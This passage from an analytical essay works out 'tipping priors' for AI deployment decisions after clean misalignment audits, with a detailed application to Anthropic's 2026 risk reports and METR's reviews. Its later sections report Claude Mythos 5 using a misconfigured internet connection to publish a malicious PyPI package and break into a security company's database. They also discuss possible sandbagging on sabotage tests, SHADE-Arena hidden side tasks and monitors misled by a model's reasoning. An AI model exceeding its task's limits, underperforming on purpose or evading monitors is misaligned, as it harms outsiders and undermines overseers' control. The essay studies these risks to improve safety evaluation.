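| Harm probability (h) | 10% (plausible range 5% to 20%) | Outside experts' estimates of capability, access, opportunity and safeguards |
| Miss rate (m) | 30% (plausible range 15% to 60%) | The audit passed 5 of 18 models with planted sabotage goals |
| Pass rate (s) | 90% | The audit passed 17 of 18 sound models |
| Tipping prior (p*) | 2.9% (range 0.75% to 10.9%) | Calculation from the entries above |

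Five misses in 18 give an estimated miss rate of 30% rather than 28% because the auditor uses the posterior mean under a uniform prior, as in the earlier calculations for small tests. The 95% upper bound is about 50%, but the plausible range goes up to 60% because real misalignment may be harder to find than the planted kind. The lowest tipping prior comes from using the highest miss rate and the highest harm probability, and the highest tipping prior comes from using the lowest value of each.

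Most readers will remember only a sentence or two, so the wording matters. For the main example, the auditor could write:

> On the assumptions listed, the clean result supports deploying the model for a year if, leaving this audit aside, you put the chance that it has a hidden goal of sabotage at 2.9% (about 1 in 34) or less, but not if you put it higher. The 2.9% is a cutoff, not an estimate of that chance, and it would fall to 0.75% under less favourable but plausible assumptions.

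### Fixing the inputs before the audit

The ranges in the table are wide enough for an auditor to reach almost any verdict the developer wants. Suppose the developer needs approval from a board member whose prior is 10%. She should refuse, given the published inputs.

The auditor, who already knows that the result is clean, takes another look at the inputs. Three of the five planted models that passed had aroused some suspicion, so he now counts them as caught, although a real model that aroused the same suspicion would still have passed. That leaves two misses in 18 and halves the miss rate to 15%. He also decides that the company's monitoring is better than he thought and cuts the chance of evading the safeguards from 50% to 25%, which halves the harm probability to 5%. The acceptable posterior is now 2% and the likelihood ratio is six, so

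odds(p*) = (2/98) × 6 = 12/98

and the tipping prior rises from 2.9% to 10.9%. The board member's residual risk falls from 0.36% to 0.09%, and she should now accept deployment. Either change could go unnoticed in a long report, and neither the model nor its audit result is any different.

Researchers can prevent this by *preregistration*, or recording their plans before they collect data. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Gringras preregistered a comparison of six models on four safety benchmarks and listed 29 choices that an analyst could have made differently. One was how to recognise a refusal to answer. Using keywords instead of an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings.

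*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) compares such choices to the habits that inflated false positives in research on people, such as stopping when the results look good or changing the outcome measure afterwards. An auditor who stops at the first clean result, or redefines "clean" after reading the transcripts, does much the same. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites evidence that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who have used it generally recommend it.

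The audit plan should fix every input in the table, the number of attempts allowed and the rule for scoring planted models. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends that evaluators of dangerous capabilities agree on the threshold at the design stage rather than debate it during the evaluation. Publishing the whole plan early could reveal the tests to the developer, or to the model if the plan ends up in its training data. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body that vouches for them in the report. An auditor could deposit the plan with such a body.

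The plan should also include the range of priors that the decision-makers and outside reviewers consider plausible. If that range is 1% to 6%, the auditor can calculate in advance that a clean result will justify deployment at every prior in the range only if the miss rate is about 14% or lower. An auditor who expects a miss rate of 30% can then strengthen the audit before running it. If the group chose its range after seeing the 2.9% threshold, someone could lower the top of the range from 6% to 2.5% and claim that the clean result justified deployment.

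Fixing the inputs in advance shouldn't stop an auditor from correcting a mistake. After registering the study, Gringras realised that questions meant to measure sycophancy did not test a safety property, registered an addendum with a new benchmark, and kept the old questions as a control. If a model turns out to recognise tests far more often than the auditor expected, the auditor should raise the assumed miss rate and report both the planned threshold and the revised one. An outside reviewer should have to approve any revision that raises the threshold, because those revisions deserve more suspicion than ones that lower it.

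### What happened to the E-value

Epidemiologists have nearly a decade of experience with a similar measure, the *E-value*. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced it in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* to show how strong hidden confounding would have to be to explain away a finding. A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. In one study they discuss, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed ones. The investigators had adjusted for family income and education but not for smoking, which could have made mothers less likely to breastfeed and babies more likely to die.

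For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9) ≈ 7.3

A hidden factor associated with both formula feeding and infant death by risk ratios of 7.3 each could therefore explain the whole difference. If one association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The lower end of the study's confidence interval, 1.8, gives an E-value of 3.0. Critics had complained that researchers could choose whichever assumptions made their results look robust in this kind of analysis. With an E-value, researchers report only how strong the confounding would have to be, and readers judge whether that is plausible.

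Many researchers reported E-values without judging whether confounding strong enough to explain away their results was plausible. In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) examined 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Only 19 of the papers compared them with the strength of confounding expected in their field, and only 14 concluded that confounding probably threatened a main finding. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it likely, so E-values seem to have had little influence on their conclusions. A year earlier, the same three researchers had warned in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* that automatic calculation might give people an excuse not to think seriously about confounding.

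Some researchers adopted a pass mark for the E-value, although VanderWeele and Ding had refused to propose one because of the harm done by the 0.05 cut-off for p-values. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver*, a paper on testicular cancer, describes 1.25 as the usual minimum for a "putatively causal relationship". A risk about 4% higher in the exposed group gives an E-value of 1.25.

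VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accepted that the survey had documented real misuse and thought researchers were probably omitting small E-values. But they pointed out that 52 of the 69 comparison papers without E-values had not discussed unmeasured confounding at all. They recommended that researchers also report the E-value for the confidence limit, name the likely confounders, and compare the E-value with the strength of measured factors. They also wanted journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis, so that researchers could not omit an inconvenient one.

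Better reporting may not be enough if readers cannot judge the reported quantity. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, ran a simulation based on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, with 14 recorded characteristics as the only confounders. Ignoring all 14 raised the risk ratio between certain painkillers and later psychiatric diagnoses only from 1.15 to 1.24, which has an E-value of 1.79. Yet the combined strength of the 14, measured as the E-value requires, was at least 9.9 for painkiller use and 261 for diagnosis. A reader who compared those figures with 1.79 would have concluded that confounding could easily explain the whole association, when it explained only a small part.

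Readers can also be too optimistic if they consider confounders one at a time, because many modest ones can add up. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) conceded this in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* and advised looking for better data when several strong confounders are missing.

The same mistake is easy to make with a tipping prior. A reader who gives each of ten distinct dangerous goals a 0.5% chance may think the total is well below 2.9%, although together they make about 5%. The auditor should therefore ask for one prior covering every kind of misalignment that the threshold covers, and list those kinds beside it. *Associations of cannabis use, tobacco use, and incident anxiety*, a review of cannabis, tobacco and mental illness, did something similar for confounders. Experts agreed on which factors a study ought to adjust for, and a table showed which studies had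 done so. An audit report could similarly show which dangerous goals the auditors tested for and which they did not.

Two other habits are worth copying from the E-value's defenders. Developers should commit to publishing a tipping prior for every model they audit, so that they cannot publish only the high ones. Nobody should call a clean result robust without comparing the tipping prior with the priors people recorded beforehand.

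### Misreadings and how to prevent them

Someone who skims the report may mistake the tipping prior of 2.9% for the probability that the model is misaligned. A better audit would then make the model seem more dangerous, because a lower miss rate raises the tipping prior. A low tipping prior is also not evidence of misalignment. Similarly, VanderWeele and Ding point out that a small E-value is not evidence that a treatment has no effect.

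To prevent this, the auditor can keep the number out of headlines and always print it in a sentence that starts from the reader's own prior, as in the statement above. The denial should come straight after it. A 2026 review of diabetes drugs, *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes*, follows its E-values of 1.63 for the main estimate and 1.16 for the confidence limit with a note that they are not evidence of causality. Careful wording can still fail, and Greenland, Senn and colleagues warn in *Statistical Tests, P-values, Confidence Intervals, and Power* that no interpretation of those statistics is at once simple, intuitive, correct and foolproof. Before publishing the statement, an auditor could show it to a few board members and ask them what the 2.9% means.

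People may also treat a high tipping prior as proof that the model is safe, or give the audit too much credit for it. In the main example, the tipping prior is 75% with a harm probability of 0.2%, but it would be 50% without the audit, so most of it comes from the low harm probability. Printing the thresholds with and without the audit side by side makes this clear.

For the same reason, regulators should not set a universal pass mark. If they required a tipping prior of at least 5%, the developer in the main example could meet it by halving either the miss rate or the harm probability.

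The threshold can also mislead readers into seeing a sharp divide between safe and dangerous. Two board members with priors of 2.8% and 3.0% would reach opposite verdicts, even though their residual risks are 0.095% and 0.102%. Reports can avoid this by publishing the whole curve of residual risk against the prior. The table gives points on that curve for the main example and for the two ends of the plausible ranges.

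| Prior | Residual risk with favourable inputs (h = 5%, m = 15%) | Residual risk in the main example (h = 10%, m = 30%) | Residual risk with unfavourable inputs (h = 20%, m = 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.004% | 0.017% | 0.067% |
| 1% | 0.008% | 0.034% | 0.13% |
| 2% | 0.017% | 0.068% | 0.27% |
| 5% | 0.043% | 0.17% | 0.68% |
| 10% | 0.091% | 0.36% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.20% | 0.77% | 2.9% |

How the auditor draws the curve may matter too. Psychologists use the term *cliff effect* for a sharp drop in people's confidence when a result crosses a conventional threshold. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) reports that ordinary confidence-interval plots did not fix this and may have made it worse, while plots that showed uncertainty as a gradient or a tapering shape reduced it in one of its experiments. The plots showed averages rather than risk, but the results suggest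 drawing the uncertainty around the curve as shading that fades out instead of a band with hard edges.

The shading would also draw attention to the inputs, where the uncertainty is larger. For a reader with a 2% prior, residual risk is about 16 times as high with the unfavourable inputs as with the favourable ones, while raising the prior from 2.8% to 3.0% increases it by only about 7%. A board whose members all have priors close to the threshold would therefore do better to question the miss rate and the harm probability than to argue over whether each prior is above or below 2.9%.

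## Applying the method to Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026 that assess whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The February report concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, and the August report on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Each has a section on misaligned models that tamper with important work, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Those sections contain most of the information needed to calculate a tipping prior, but they use words such as "unlikely" and "low" instead of probabilities.

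The table matches Anthropic's February claims and its August claims to the terms of the calculation.

| Term | February: Opus 4.6 | August: Mythos 5 and Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (p) | Claim 1: current training is "relatively unlikely" to produce dangerous coherent goals | Claims 3.1 to 3.3: earlier models, deliberately misaligned models and the training process all suggest that severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" |
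| Clean result | Claim 2: the alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Claim 3.4: the assessment makes severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" |
| Miss rate (m) | Claim 3: Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding such goals | Claim 1: models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities |
| Harm probability (h) | Claim 4 and the safeguards: limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult | Claims 5 and 6: safeguards are "likely" to mitigate harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from the pervasive kind |

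None of the numbered claims includes a pass rate or a tolerance. In February Anthropic wrote that its work as a whole passed a "societal cost-benefit test", which is the trade-off approach to setting a tolerance, but it gave no figures for the benefit or the loss.

### The case for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's prior for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the record of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4.5 had consistently pursued a hidden goal, people would probably have seen warning signs, because they had used it widely, including for fairly high-stakes work. The two models were similar in training and ability, so Anthropic thought their goals were unlikely to differ dramatically. It acknowledged that this reasoning would not apply to a model much more capable than its predecessor.

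Anthropic also argued that its training gave models little reason to seek power. It had no precise way to measure this, so it gave Opus 4.5 the full training code and asked it to score, from 0 to 100, how strongly each training environment encouraged power-seeking or broad ambitions. Apart from a few environments where the grader failed to run, none scored above 18. This evidence relies on one Claude model's honesty about the training of the next, but it does not rely on the audit, so it can be used to help set the prior.

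The best evidence about the miss rate comes from tests on models that Anthropic deliberately made misaligned. An automated audit caught seven of ten models with planted quirks, and a human working with an automated agent caught all three overt saboteurs. In another exercise, the automated audit rated four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as less aligned than the ordinary versions. Together, these audits caught 14 of 17 models. Starting from a uniform prior, that gives a mean miss rate of 4/19, or about 21%.

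Pooling such different exercises is crude. The models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and few had learned to hide anything. Anthropic worked hard to make the fault difficult to find in only one major exercise, which involved a single small model. But Anthropic had since improved its methods, and the full assessment of Opus 4.6 used more of them than any of these tests did.

Anthropic's other evidence for Claim 3 concerns the model's ability to deceive. In SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which a model must complete a hidden side task under monitoring, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason at length. Anthropic concluded that a model with similar skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. This is convincing for a model that keeps trying, because if every failure exposed it, its chance of getting through five independent attempts would be about 1 in 5,300.

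A patient model could avoid that risk by not misbehaving during the audit. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testers would see nothing, yet still do so at least once in a large deployment. But the researchers failed to draw out the model's full ability at this task and had no confidence in the results. There is therefore very little direct evidence about the miss rate for a patient model.

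### A tipping prior for February

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative, and neither Anthropic nor METR has proposed or endorsed them. The miss rate is the pooled 21%. The pass rate is 90%, the harm probability 10% and the tolerance 0.1%, as in the main example. The misalignment in question is a dangerous coherent goal, and the acceptable posterior is again 1%, so

p* = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.21) ≈ 4.1%

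Someone who takes "relatively unlikely" to mean 2% could accept deployment, and someone who takes it to mean 10% could not.

Anthropic is mainly concerned with sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by something like half or more. The harm probability here is the chance of such sabotage, not of the catastrophe itself. If the initial likelihood of catastrophe were 2%, a 50% increase would add one percentage point, so a 0.1% chance of sabotage would add only about 0.001 percentage points. In this example, applying a tolerance for catastrophe to the chance of sabotage would be about 100 times too strict.

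The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Tipping prior |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability | 50% to 1% | 0.85% to 32% |
| Tolerance | 0.01% to 1% | 0.43% to 32% |
| Miss rate | 90% to 5% | 1% to 15% |
| Pass rate | 60% to 100% | 2.8% to 4.6% |

The tolerance is a choice rather than an estimate, so the most valuable missing estimate is the harm probability, followed by the miss rate. The pass rate matters much less over this range, so the thin evidence for it is less of a problem. The auditor in the saboteur exercise cleared both benign models, but a quick manual review of the four ordinary versions of Sonnet 4 found some concerning behaviour in all of them.

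We can also calculate how strong the audit must have been to justify Anthropic's move from "relatively unlikely" before the assessment to "very low" after it. If "very low" means 1% and "relatively unlikely" means 5%, the clean result needs a likelihood ratio of about 5.2, which with a 90% pass rate means a miss rate of at most 17%. If "relatively unlikely" means 20%, the miss rate can be at most 3.6%. The pooled miss rate of 21% is too high in either case, so Anthropic has to rely on its evidence that Opus 4.6 was bad at deception.

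Anthropic had made much the same argument in a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR, an outside reviewer, reviewed the version of 11 February and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the assessment's sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, which suggested that similar behaviour remained undetected.

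METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence for keeping the model in use, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so the tipping prior for the release decision has to be calculated without it.

### The August report

By August, Anthropic had a more formal argument, in which it divided naturally arising misalignment into misalignment it already knew about, unknown pervasive misalignment, and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each kind, it considered how likely the misalignment was, how much harm it might do, and whether safeguards would prevent that harm. This argument closely resembles the sum over kinds described earlier.

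The model certainly has its known misalignment, so there is no prior to dispute, and no audit result can lower the probability. The case for tolerating it therefore depends entirely on the harm being improbable. Anthropic's Claim 2 addresses this by arguing that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Any risk that remains from known misalignment reduces the amount of risk from hidden goals that can be tolerated.

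Suppose, again for illustration, that the total tolerance is 0.1% and known misalignment carries a 0.02% risk, leaving 0.08% for the unknown kinds. Suppose also that "somewhat likely" to be mitigated means 60%, and that a pervasively misaligned model has a 50% chance of causing the harm if nothing stops it. The probability that it causes the harm is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. With a pass rate of 90%, each unknown kind has its own tipping prior.

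| Unknown misalignment | Miss rate | Harm probability | Tipping prior if it is the only unknown kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pervasive | 20% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Context-dependent | 70% | 1% | 10.1% |

A reader whose priors are 1% for pervasive misalignment and 3% for context-dependent misalignment has a total of about 0.9, below the combined limit of 1, and can accept deployment. If the context-dependent prior is 5% instead, the total is about 1.1, and the reader should refuse.

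The two thresholds also depend on the risk from known misalignment. If new evidence raised that risk from 0.02% to 0.08%, the remaining tolerance would be only 0.02%. The tipping prior would drop from 1.8% to about 0.45% for pervasive misalignment, and from 10.1% to about 2.6% for context-dependent misalignment. Learning that a model is reckless can therefore make deployment unacceptable to someone even if their opinion about hidden goals hasn't changed.

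### From "very low" to "low"

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

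That explains what prompted the change but not which part of the calculation changed. The incidents could have raised the risk from known misalignment, the prior for unknown misalignment, the miss rate or the harm probability. These have different remedies. For example, improving the audit could lower the miss rate but not the risk from a fault the company already knew about.

The size of the change is also unclear, since a move from "very low" to "low" might be from 0.01% to 0.05% or from 0.1% to 1%. The ratings are not strictly comparable because they cover different models and the definition of the threat changed from catastrophic outcomes in February to significantly harmful outcomes in August. A broader definition of harm raises its probability even if the model stays the same.

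### Evidence that supports more than one claim

Anthropic uses some of its evidence for both the prior and the miss rate. In February it cited the alignment assessment in its case for Claim 1, as evidence that training had given Opus 4.6 good values. To avoid counting the audit twice, a reader should judge Claim 1 only from the training process and the record of earlier models.

Anthropic also used its low prior to support a low miss rate. It could not easily rule out that Opus 4.6 had deliberately underperformed on tests of its ability to sabotage, but thought this unlikely "for the reasons discussed in Claim 1", which are mostly reasons to think the model is not misaligned. Those reasons cannot lower the miss rate, because it is calculated only over misaligned models.

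The mistake can be large. Suppose an audit misses 10% of misaligned models that took the sabotage tests honestly and 80% of those that deliberately underperformed, and that 40% of misaligned models would underperform. The miss rate is then 38%, and with an acceptable posterior of 1% and a pass rate of 90%, the tipping prior is 2.3%. Someone with a 5% prior might instead use the overall chance of deliberate underperformance, which is 5% × 40%, or 2%, and get a miss rate of 11.4% and a tipping prior of 7.4%. They would then accept a model they should refuse, because their 5% prior is below 7.4% but above 2.3%.

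In the August report, Claims 3.1 and 3.4 both relied on Claim 1, which concerns covert capabilities. Anthropic used Claim 1 to argue both that the assessment would have exposed a misaligned model and that earlier models would have shown signs of pervasive misalignment if they had it. If models are better at concealment than the company believes, both arguments fail. Claims 3.1 and 3.4 therefore provide less reassurance than two independent findings would.

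The deliberately misaligned models bear on both the prior and the miss rate. Anthropic found it hard to produce a model with a coherent hidden goal, even on purpose, and took this as evidence that ordinary training would rarely produce one by accident. That is a fair reason to lower the prior, though Anthropic became less confident in it after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment. The difficulty also meant that the auditors practised mostly on models whose misalignment was inconsistent or easy to draw out, which is a reason to doubt a low miss rate.

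### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

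The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work.

In the terms of the calculation, METR's agreement depends on a low harm probability, not on the clean audit. An invented example shows how much this matters. The tolerance stays at 0.1% and the pass rate at 90%, and the model's limited capabilities hold the harm probability to 0.5%. A more capable successor has ten times the harm probability, and the audit is twice as likely to miss its misalignment.

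| Model | Harm probability | Miss rate | Tipping prior without an audit | Tipping prior after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capabilities | 0.5% | 21% | 20% | 52% |
| More capable successor | 5% | 42% | 2% | 4.2% |

A board member with a 10% prior could approve the weaker model without any audit, but should reject its successor even after a clean one. If she thought the audit had made the weaker model acceptable, she might expect an equally clean report to justify approving the successor.

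The limits on capability may not last long. In February, none of the 16 staff Anthropic surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but Anthropic expected near-future models to cross its threshold for autonomy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research too much. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Models that can do more of a company's research are also likely to have more access and more opportunities for sabotage, so their probability of causing harm needs a new estimate.

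### What the break-ins imply for the prior

The incidents are more concrete than verbal ratings. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, the model decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, found a disposable email service instead, and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter a security company's live database.

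In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a preliminary account that treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic initially believed they meant it. By September it had decided that their reasoning was biased. When investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

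*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a criticism of the company for telling Congress in a letter, which it later walked back, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The calculation can include both the misconfiguration and the model's recklessness. The misconfiguration gave the model access to real systems, which is part of the harm probability, while the recklessness is a fault in the model. The misconfiguration also cannot explain everything, because in the UK AI Security Institute's test Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still went beyond the exercise.

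The probability that Mythos 5 is reckless in this way is now close to 100%, so a prior of 2% or 10% would be irrelevant. Newer models have the fault too. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

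The evidence about hidden goals is much weaker. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task, and a model with a secret long-term plan would have had good reason to avoid such a conspicuous attack. But Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when investigators described a question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Readings of its internal activity were also weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed. If a reader thinks this pattern is twice as likely from a model with a hidden goal as from one without, a prior of 1% rises to about 2%, just above the illustrative threshold of 1.8% for pervasive misalignment. A reader who thinks a model with a hidden goal would have avoided drawing attention would lower their prior instead.

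The incidents also weaken the argument from earlier models' good behaviour. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 carried out a break-in that nobody at Anthropic noticed until August. This happened in a test rather than in public use, but it shows that a lack of warning signs is reassuring only if someone would have seen them. Suppose a reader starts with a prior of 10% and assumes that Opus 4.6 would share any hidden goal its predecessor had. If only 5% of such goals would have gone unnoticed in the predecessor, its clean record lowers the prior to about 0.6%. If half would have gone unnoticed, the prior falls only to 5.3%, which is above the illustrative February threshold of 4.1%.

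### What "clean" has to mean

Whether the audits of these models were clean depends on the kind of misalignment. The incidents do not overturn a clean result for coherent hidden goals, but they show that the audits missed the severity of the models' willingness to harm outsiders in pursuit of a task. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing had found milder forms of misalignment but did not reveal any this severe. A reader told only that the audits were "clean" could easily have assumed that this covered both kinds.

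Anthropic also already had the evidence in its own files. All four incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations that it regularly runs before release, but its alignment auditors had not detected them. An audit misses misalignment if nobody reads the transcript that shows it, so a miss rate estimated from planted models should include the chance of this happening. An experiment with a handful of models and attentive auditors will tend to leave that chance out.

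Ordinary audit scenarios might also have missed the behaviour because the incident runs were long, involving between 10 and 34 hours of active work. When investigators replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder to stay within the task's scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A model could therefore follow an instruction in an audit made up of short exchanges but ignore the same instruction later in a long task.

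The same biased reasoning can defeat a safeguard as well as an audit. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated. However, the company's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the cyber classifiers on its released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. The harm probability may therefore be much lower for a released model than for the same model under test.

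That difference matters because the damage occurred before release. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these tests, where the internet connection was an error, from the British one, where it was intended. In both cases the testing was a deployment with access to the outside world. A tipping prior based on the released product's safeguards would not have applied to the testing, and the audit meant to inform the decision had not finished. Before a developer connects an unaudited model to real systems, the probability of harm needs to be low enough to accept without a clean audit.
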